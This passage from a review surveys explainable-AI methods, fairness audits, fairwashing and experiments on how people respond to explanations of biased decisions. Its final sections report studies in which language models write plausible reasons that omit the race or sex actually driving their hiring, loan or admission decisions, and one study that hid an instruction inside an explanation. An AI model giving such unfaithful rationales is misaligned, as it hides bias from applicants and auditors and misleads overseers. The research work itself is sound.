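Overall fidelity counts every applicant equally, so a small group has little effect on it. If all the disagreements fall in the smaller group, the error in the gap can reach (1 − fidelity)/*w*, where *w* is that group's share of applicants. With 95 per cent fidelity, this is 10 points for two groups of equal size and 50 points if the minority makes up a tenth of applicants. In the second case, an auditor would need a surrogate with 99.5 per cent fidelity to be sure of the gap to within five points.

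Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove an exact version of this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. If each wrong approval counts as +1 and each wrong refusal as −1, and these errors are averaged over each group, the difference between the two averages equals the error in the gap. Opposite errors therefore cancel out. If the surrogate wrongly approved ten minority applicants and wrongly refused the ten whom the lender approved, its fidelity for the minority would be only 80 per cent, but its gap would be correct.

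Equal fidelity across groups does not guarantee that a surrogate shows the true gap in approval rates either. A surrogate that wrongly refused 45 majority applicants and wrongly approved five minority applicants would have 95 per cent fidelity in both groups, yet it would show a gap of 40 points instead of 50. An auditor therefore needs the lender's actual decisions to calculate the true gap, as well as fidelity by group, which limits how wrong the surrogate's gap can be.

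Fidelity also measures only whether the decisions match, not whether the reasons do. Rudin warns that a surrogate can imitate a model almost perfectly while using different inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the arrest data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate that uses race could closely match a model that does not. In Rudin's view, ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded from its own statistical model that COMPAS depended on race. Likewise, a surrogate that leaves out race does not prove that the model does too. Rudin would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

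### How honest explanations go wrong

A surrogate can lose a minority without anyone intending it. Whoever builds one wants few disagreements and few rules. Rudin gives a formula for fitting readable models that works for surrogates too, if a "wrong" case means one on which the surrogate differs from the black box. It minimises

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of cases, or ten of the 1,000 applicants. A rule that raises fidelity for the minority by nine points is therefore not worth adding if it corrects only nine applicants, whereas a rule that raises fidelity for the majority by little more than one point is worth adding because it corrects 12.

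Different explanation methods can also give different accounts of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them often encountered this problem. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

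*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these conflicts are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. Disagreement between explanations is evidence of an unstable method only if they make the same assumptions about, for example, how to fill in unknown inputs. This is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one explanation and cannot tell what another method would have shown.

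The explanation can also depend on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 data sets and compared how SHAP ranked their inputs. The comparison covered only cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68 per cent of the total. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings for models built from decision trees were closer to one another than to those for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

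One test used census records of 200 people for whom a tree-based model and logistic regression made the same income predictions. The most important inputs were usually marital status, family relationship and occupation for the tree-based model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor who checked only whether sex was among the top three inputs would object to logistic regression and pass the tree-based model, although their predictions for these 200 people were the same. The models might still treat other people differently. Across all the data sets, logistic regression was about 3.5 points less accurate than the most accurate tree-based model, so some of the disagreement in top inputs may reflect real differences between the models.

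### Groups that get worse explanations

Popoola and Sheppard's claim that some groups receive less accurate explanations has better support in studies that measured explanation quality by group. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets, then explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate. The table gives the average fidelity gap between groups for LIME, in percentage points.

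| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's linear formula probably suits logistic regression better than a neural network. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. SHAP had no such gaps when it used every input, because its values then add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when researchers limited the explanation to fewer inputs, like a refusal letter that gives four reasons.

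The worst-served group could be the majority. In the income data, fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below fidelity for the other sex. Both figures can be right only if the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the people, which in these data means men. Making the groups equal in size in the training data did not reliably close the gaps for surrogates, and in one case it widened them.

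Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, measured fidelity differently, by slightly altering the inputs that an explanation treated as unimportant and recording how much the prediction changed. A large change means that the explanation missed something. Fidelity differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of data, model and explanation method, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks. Across five measures of explanation quality, they found significant differences in 30 of 162 combinations. Chance alone would produce about eight at most, so some of the differences are probably real, but most combinations showed no significant difference.

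Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found differences far more often when they explained language models' judgements of text about men and women. Of 5,040 test results, 72.4 per cent showed a significant difference between the sexes. Several tasks asked the model to identify the gender in a sentence, so gender mattered more than it normally would in a loan decision. The differences persisted in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences identical except for gendered words, so biased training text cannot be the only cause.

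A company can also ask a language model to turn SHAP values into a letter, which can introduce further errors. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters to people with an unfavourable prediction, 100 from each of four data sets. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience usually sounds better. The women were twice as likely as the men to have this much experience. As a result, 70 per cent of the men's letters but only 37 per cent of the women's correctly stated whether the most important input helped or hurt.

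The two most faithful language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no such differences in accuracy between groups. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to law school applicants and the prompt included their race, 38 per cent of letters to non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12 per cent of letters to white applicants. The letters were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room for the explanation. On average, letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt left out race. Removing race from the prompt solved this problem but would not have prevented the mistakes about work experience.

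### Fairwashing and the case for readable models

Some companies may have reasons to prefer a misleading explanation. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for promoting the perception that a model respects ethical values when it may not. Researchers have shown that people can produce fair-looking explanations for unfair models. An outsider who sees only the explanation cannot tell fairwashing from an honest simplification that leaves out how the model treats a minority, so she needs the same evidence in either case.

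Rudin's remedy is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. If the lender's model is itself a short list of rules, the published rules match its decisions exactly for every group.

Readable models can predict as well as black boxes, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate. The three rules from Florida are one example, and Rudin gives another from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that a readable model can often match a black box partly because many models for the same task are about equally accurate.

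Complexity can also cause unfairness. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries that COMPAS needs, most questionnaires will contain at least one error. With 130 independent entries, the share would be about 73 per cent. Two identical defendants could then receive different scores because of a typing error. A defendant can check for such mistakes far more easily in a model with three rules.

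Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker law would make companies report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Either law would make it easier to see how a model works, but neither would require the model to be fair. One of Rudin's own rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its wording does not show how many Black and white defendants it covers, or whether police arrested both groups equally often for the same conduct. The rule that refused everyone from one district was just as clear. A penalty on the number of rules can also make a readable model less accurate for a small group, just as it can make a surrogate less faithful.

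*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* offers a partial answer. Developers can search the many accurate models for the one that scores best on a chosen measure of fairness. An auditor could use the same search to test a lender's claim that no fairer model would predict as well. Someone still has to choose the measure, and if the records are biased, the search may pick the wrong model.

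### What different safeguards prove

Auditors can ask for stronger evidence than an explanation, but each kind depends on its own assumptions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and each applicant's group | The exact gap in approval rates among these applicants | The records are complete and the group labels are right |
| Fidelity by group | The most by which a surrogate can misstate the gap | The test cases resemble real applicants |
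| Running the model on the auditor's own cases | How this model treats those cases | The company uses the same model for applicants |
| Cryptographic proof of fairness | A secret model meets a stated fairness test | The test is suitable, and its data represent applicants and are new to the company |

Decision records are the simplest evidence. In the example, they show approval rates of 60 and 10 per cent. If the auditor treats the 1,000 applicants as a sample of future ones, the 50-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points. Checking equalized odds would also require outcomes for refused applicants, which the records lack.

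A company may be unwilling to hand over its model because a competitor could copy it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how cryptography lets the company prove facts about a model it keeps secret. The company first publishes a commitment, which reveals nothing about the model but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to a different one. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. For example, the proof might show that approval rates for two groups in the audit data differ by less than five percentage points. The company can also prove to each later applicant that the committed model produced their decision.

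These proofs can be mathematically sound and still mislead, because a model may pass an audit on data its developer already knew and then behave very differently towards new applicants. Luck and colleagues therefore want auditors to use fresh data independent of the model and its training data. They reviewed nine recent schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, often because those six relied on public data sets.

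*FairZK* (2025) presents a system that calculates a fairness measure from a model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without needing a particular set of audit data. The result is therefore only as reliable as that summary. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, which is fast enough for an occasional audit.

Cryptography cannot determine which fairness criterion a company should have to meet, and a proof that a model is calibrated would protect applicants no better than calibration itself does.

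## How people respond when biased decisions are explained

Few people who deal with automated decisions can audit the model behind them. A loan officer, for example, sees a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide whether to follow it. Supporters of explanation tools hope that explanations will help such people recognise and overrule biased recommendations. Researchers have tested this in experiments, usually with paid participants recruited online.

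### Noticing bias, rating fairness and deciding fairly

The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people notice a model's bias, how fair they say the model is, and whether their own decisions treat groups more equally. A loan officer might notice that a model gives women lower scores than similar men, call it unfair, and still refuse every woman it recommends refusing. Her colleague might think the same model is fair but approve many of those women because he trusts his own judgement more.

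Researchers need different evidence for each outcome. To test whether people notice a bias, researchers must know that the bias exists, so they usually build it into the model themselves. They need only a questionnaire to learn how fair people think a model is. To learn whether explanations lead to fairer decisions, they have to record people's decisions about each group and compare them with the decisions of people who saw no explanation.

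Early studies mostly collected ratings. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of them. Binns and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best at making decisions seem just. Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that examples of similar cases helped people spot unequal treatment. People who saw descriptions of how the inputs affected the decision were more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to call it fair.

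A high rating is weak evidence about the model itself. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the system could earn about as much trust as real ones.

### Loans refused because of gender or university

Goyal and colleagues measured all three outcomes in one experiment. Their 350 participants, all in the United States, looked at profiles of people seeking small loans and predicted whether each would repay on time. The profiles came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender so that women were more likely to have repaid late. A model that used gender therefore learned to recommend against women. Another model used the applicant's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because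 some of the universities were women's colleges.

Each participant worked with one of the two models and judged ten applicants. The model recommended approving three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's approval rate was 0.67 times the men's, below the four-fifths threshold. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

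All participants then read a disclosure that the model approved women far less often than men and failed the four-fifths rule. In the university version, some participants also saw a chart showing which universities had mostly female or mostly male students. The others read a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows the main changes. The approval ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

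| What the researchers added | Source of bias | Rated fairness (1 to 5) | Women approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gender | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanation | University | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Disclosure of bias, with explanation | Gender | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| Disclosure of bias, with explanation | University | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
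| Disclosure of bias and proxy link, with explanation | University | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
| Disclosure of bias and proxy link, no explanation | University | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |

When explanations exposed the direct bias by showing that gender counted against women, participants rated the model as less fair, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. Neither measure changed significantly in the university version. The chart showed that a particular college lowered an applicant's chances, but to recognise the bias, participants had to know that it was a women's college and connect that with gender. The explanations did make participants feel better able to anticipate this model's decisions, without noticing its bias.

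In both versions, explanations led participants to approve fewer women, while approvals of men did not change significantly. Participants' comments suggest why. Many who saw the gender bar wrote that they were trying to ignore it, but some then found enough other negative bars to justify a refusal. In the university version, participants without a chart relied on their own opinion of a college, while those with a chart tended to go by how the model weighted it. One of them wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suspect that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

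Explanations also raised participants' accuracy, by about four points in the gender version and two in the university version. But the researchers had built the data so that women were less likely to repay. They used the same assumption to estimate who would repay, so refusing more women tended to raise measured accuracy.

Without explanations, telling participants about the bias had no significant effect in either version. Also telling them about the proxy link made them rate the university model as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. The same information did improve decisions when participants could also see the bar charts, probably because they learned from the disclosure what was wrong with the model and could see in the charts which applicants it affected.

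This improvement mostly reversed the harm the explanations had done. Participants who had both the charts and the full disclosure produced an approval ratio only 0.03 higher than participants who had neither, which was not a significant difference. Goyal and colleagues therefore do not recommend the combination for making decisions fairer, but they do recommend disclosure if an organisation is going to show explanations anyway.

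No group in the experiment judged the second set of applicants without a disclosure, so practice may have caused some of the change. In a questionnaire between the two sets, participants also said whether the model was fair across genders, and this question may have prompted them to think about gender fairness.

Participants in every condition still made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone. Those who trusted AI more in general were less likely to recognise the university bias and made less equal decisions before the disclosure. Disclosure did not persuade everyone. One participant wrote afterwards that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

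### Lower bids for Black hosts

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) also found that explanations made decisions less equal. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents and bid for rooms based on profiles taken from Airbnb listings in New York City. The profiles included the host's race. A participant earned half of what she saved from her client's budget, but nothing if she bid below the host's asking price.

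Four groups of participants saw an AI model's prediction of that price, and a fifth group had no model. The model was either strongly biased against Black hosts or hardly biased, and its prediction came with or without an explanation. The explanations used SHAP values to colour each item in the listing according to whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

The study expressed bids as a percentage of the client's budget and subtracted each participant's average bid to white hosts from her average bid to Black hosts. A negative number means lower bids to Black hosts.

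| | Median difference, all ten listings | Median difference, two nearly identical listings |
|---|---|---|
| Model with little bias | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model with strong bias | −8.2 | −3.2 |
| No explanation | −1.1 | 0 |
| Explanation | −2.3 | −3.6 |

The last two rows combine both models. For the nearly identical listings, the difference with explanations is about $7 on a budget of $200. Across all ten listings, explanations had a smaller effect than the model's bias, but both effects were statistically significant.

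The explanations for the strongly biased model clearly showed that it predicted lower prices for Black hosts. Many participants seem to have treated this as useful information about the market rather than as a reason to object. The information was partly correct, because Black hosts in the data charged $135 on average, while white hosts charged $162 for comparable listings. Participants were paid for guessing prices well and had no financial reason to bid equally. The experiment therefore tests what people do when they may profit from following a biased model, as a lender also might.

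In the next ten tasks, participants bid without the model, and the differences between the five groups disappeared. Wang and colleagues point out that ten tasks without feedback may be too few for people to learn how a model behaves.

### Overriding the right recommendations and the wrong ones

Schoeffer and colleagues studied when people override an AI system. Participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with extra pay for correct answers. The AI system's recommendation was right for eight people and wrong for six. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors, so all six mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

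One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words that predicted gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The researchers had trained a separate model on each set of words but chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so only the explanations differed.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants whose explanations showed gendered words rated the system as less fair than those whose explanations showed relevant words. They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at picking out its mistakes, and they reversed correct stereotypical recommendations as well as wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate.

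These indiscriminate overrides nevertheless made error rates more equal between men and women. The 14 biographies show how this can happen. If a participant always follows the AI system, she misclassifies three of the four female professors and none of the three male professors, a gap of 75 points. Suppose she becomes suspicious and reverses one in three of the stereotypical recommendations, without knowing which are wrong:

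| | Always follows the AI | Reverses one in three |
|---|---|---|
| Female professors misclassified | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Male professors misclassified | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Gap | 75 points | 17 points |
| Correct answers overall | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The gap shrinks because she now makes mistakes about men too. Her decisions are fairer by the standard of equalized odds, but a male professor whom she calls a teacher does not benefit. In the experiment, explanations with job-related words instead made participants more likely to accept stereotypical recommendations, and the gaps in error rates grew, even though the AI system's recommendations were the same.

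The result for gendered words seems to contradict the loan experiment, in which an explanation that revealed the use of gender made decisions less equal. The difference may be due to what else participants saw. The gendered words gave them no good reason to accept a recommendation, and they could read the biography and judge for themselves. The loan charts showed gender as one bar among several, so participants could dismiss it and still find reasons to refuse a woman.

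### A discriminatory reason and an innocent one

People not involved in a decision also judge it by the reasons they hear. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer whom a company's AI system had turned down for a job. Some read no reason, some read that she lacked the necessary experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman.

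Participants rated the rejection as much less fair when the stated reason was Taylor's sex than when it was her experience or when they were given no reason. When the reason was her sex, they also blamed the company and the system's developer more, but not the system. Giving her experience as the reason made the system seem better explained, but did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone.

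In another experiment by Lima and colleagues, 406 people read about a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. Blame for the developer again rose most when the system gave the patient's sex as its reason. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether she died.

Innocent explanations did little to reduce blame in the hiring experiment, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation will pacify people. But participants knew about only one applicant, so they could not have noticed a pattern of rejecting women. The experiment shows that people react when an explanation openly reveals discrimination, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that an employer would avoid giving such an explanation for legal reasons. The experiment also measured only opinions, since no participant decided whom to hire.

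### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation can reveal a bias only to people who read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Participants predicted which university students would drop out. For each student, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

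In one round, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. Participants were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards. But all participants who saw the hidden instruction had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own answer as on one that did not. The experiment did not test bias, but if the same pattern holds for biased recommendations, someone who already shares a stereotype may hardly look at the explanation for a decision that fits it.

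When the AI's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their answer in 48 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched to the AI's answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The explanations therefore didn't help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

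### Displays of the model's overall bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a different kind of explanation. It is a display that shows how strongly a model is biased for or against an ethnic group, and how much each input contributes to that bias. The display resembles the disclosures in the loan experiment, but people see it while making each decision.

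The 48 participants, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the profiles from the COMPAS data and gave every group the same criminal histories and the same share of reoffenders. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a bias display. The order of these stages varied.

The researchers created the recommendations and displays themselves instead of using a real model. The recommendations favoured no group and were right half the time. The displays were generated with random numbers and showed high and low bias equally often. Participants therefore could not make better decisions by working out when to trust the AI.

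Daish and colleagues measured the difference in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group had the lower accuracy. On average, these differences were much smaller with the display than when participants decided alone, and several other measures of bias fell too. But the number of decisions also rose from stage to stage, which alone makes such differences smaller.

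Even an unbiased participant will make more mistakes about one group by chance. One extra mistake changes her accuracy for a race by 25 percentage points when there are four candidates of that race, and by about six when there are 16. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from unbiased participants who are right 60 per cent of the time, which was roughly the accuracy at every stage.

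| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The reported accuracy gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink in much the same way as chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but judging by these figures, the unequal numbers could account for the whole fall in the gaps. The gap by sex also fell about as much as the gap by race, although the displays were about ethnicity.

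In the study's other main result, the share of parole denials that were correct, meaning that the person did go on to reoffend, rose from 45 per cent when participants decided alone to 63 per cent with the display. The 45 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60 per cent of the time, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. The low figure may come from averaging over individual participants, some of whom probably denied parole to very few people.

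Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the display (57 per cent) as without it (59 per cent), and they found the system harder to use with the display. They correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time. The experiment is weak evidence that such displays make people fairer, but the idea is worth testing with a model that is actually biased and with equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

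### Matching explanations to their purpose

The experiments support different uses for different kinds of explanation.

| What people see | Noticing bias | Rated fairness | Fairness of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to gender or race | Helps | Falls | Worse for loans and rentals; smaller error gaps for occupations |
| Attribution to a proxy or to relevant-looking inputs | No clear help | No clear change for the loan proxy | Worse |
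| Short reason for a rejection | Helps if the reason itself is discriminatory | Falls if the reason is discriminatory | Not tested |
| Attribution with disclosure of the bias and proxy link | Helps | Falls | Better than attribution alone, no better than showing neither |

An organisation that wants its staff to recognise direct discrimination has good reason to show them attributions. If the bias works through a proxy, staff also need to know how the proxy relates to the protected attribute. Neither kind of information reliably makes decisions fairer. A bank should therefore check its approval rates and error rates by group after introducing explanations, even if its loan officers say they now understand the model's biases.

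### Online participants and working professionals

All seven experiments since 2023 used participants recruited online. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between groups to the explanations, but only for the people and tasks in the experiment. A loan officer knows more about credit than most participants and might recognise an implausible reason. She might also follow the model more closely because her manager expects it, or because she would have to justify every override. Online experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

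Participants also saw a few dozen cases at most. In the loan experiment, they judged applicants one at a time without seeing the whole pool, which made it hard to decide which refused women most deserved approval. A professional who handles thousands of applications could notice that the model keeps marking down applicants from the same college, but she could equally come to accept the pattern as normal. The rental experiment found no lasting effect after ten bids, but this is weak evidence of how using a biased model every day for years would affect someone.

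People who are refused themselves may also react differently from Lima's participants, who judged the rejection of a fictional stranger. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that people's views of a system's fairness depend partly on the outcome they receive. To learn how explanations affect real lending, a bank could show them to a random half of its loan officers for several months and compare the two halves' approvals and mistakes for each group of applicants.

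## How language models explain biased decisions

A bank or employer can now give an applicant's file to a language model, a program that generates text, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. An auditor might hope to find signs of bias in those reasons. Researchers have tested whether the reasons contain such signs by changing an applicant's apparent race or sex and comparing the results.

### Reasons written as text

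SHAP and LIME run a model on altered inputs and calculate their numbers from its outputs. A language model instead produces its reasons as it produces any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Nothing in this process checks that the reasons match what influenced the decision. If a CV shows both an applicant's sex and her experience, the model can write a fluent paragraph about her experience even if her sex made the difference. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies the real influences on the decision.

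A model can also write its reasons before it decides, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The decision then depends partly on that text, but *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that the text does not necessarily reveal bias. It compared a model's reasoning about the same CVs when the applicant appeared to be a Black woman or a White man. Some sentences, such as those describing an applicant as overqualified, made a rejection more likely. On average across eight CVs, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the effect of race and sex on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the CVs. Someone who reads that one applicant is overqualified cannot tell whether the model raises this objection more often for one group.

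### Testing pairs of files

The paired test comes from experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with distinctively White names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

To test a language model, a researcher makes two versions of a file that differ only in a name, a pronoun or another sign of race or sex. She gives the model each version in a separate request with the same instructions, and repeats this for many files. She then reads the reasons in the pairs where the decisions differ. Suppose she tests 1,000 CVs and gets these results:

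| | Woman's version accepted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version accepted | 500 | 20 |
| Man's version rejected | 50 | 430 |

The model accepts 55 per cent of the women's versions and 52 per cent of the men's. The three-point gap comes entirely from the 70 pairs with different decisions. If the name made no difference, chance would split those pairs about evenly. McNemar's test compares the two counts, here b = 50 and c = 20:

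χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 29² / 70 ≈ 12.0

A value this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, so the researcher can conclude that the name affected the decisions. Suppose she then finds that the model cited the applicant's sex in only four of the 70 pairs, or about 6 per cent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30 per cent of such pairs. Under its rules, repeating the applicant's name does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

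Some of the 70 decisions may have differed by chance, because language models can answer the same question differently when asked twice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7 per cent of identical repeats. If chance produced 20 changes in each direction in the example, the name accounts for only 30 of the 70. Even a model that admitted every use of sex would then cite it in only 43 per cent of those 70 pairs. A low rate is therefore most convincing when it is close to zero, or when the researcher has measured how often the answers change when the file stays the same.

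### Stereotypes behind plausible answers

In an early study reported in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions from a test of social bias. Each question asked the model to choose between two people without enough information to decide. The researchers then added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing or saying. In some explanations, the models used this evidence to justify choices that depended on a stereotype, which hid the bias.

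In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never sex. One favoured the younger woman for her problem-solving, and another favoured the older woman for her experience. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the question.

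Matton and colleagues also measured how strongly each detail in a question affected the answer and how often the explanations cited it. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the men's wealth had by far the largest effect, but no explanation cited it. Every explanation cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect.

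GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" when the question gave the men's wealth, but often chose the man who was asking for help when the researchers removed that information. The influence missing from its explanations was therefore not a simple prejudice against the poor. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups, so an unmentioned influence can come from a safeguard against bias. Omissions can also be accurate. On medical exam questions, the two OpenAI models seldom cited patients' demographic details, which had little effect on the answers.

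### Hiring with realistic instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions on 111 real CVs from information technology, changing the names to signal race and sex. All their instructions told the models not to discriminate. In a simple setting, interview rates barely differed between groups. When they added the company's name, location and a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same CVs, averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and individual wordings produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

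Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to check the models' reasoning in the settings with significant gaps, and found no mention of race or sex. They looked most closely at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. In that setting, the model chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, but its written reasoning never acknowledged race or sex.

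Leaving names out did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks listed a Howard or Morehouse alumni network on some anonymous CVs and a Georgetown or Emory network on others. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, and several models favoured applicants linked to them. College can also signal prestige or location, but further evidence points to race. Using separate examples, they found patterns in the models' internal calculations that distinguished race and sex. Neutralising those patterns also greatly reduced the college gap.

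### Loans, university places and mortgages

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unmentioned influences. One language model suggested details that might matter, and another rewrote the files to add or remove them. The researchers then tested seven models on 1,336 hiring files, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows the largest unmentioned effects of sex and of race or ethnicity.

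| Decision | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5.1 points for women (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.1 points for Black applicants (QwQ-32B) |
| Loans | 2.8 points for women (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 6.0 points for minority applicants (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| University places | 6.0 points for women (QwQ-32B) | 5.8 points against White-sounding names (Gemma 3 12B) |

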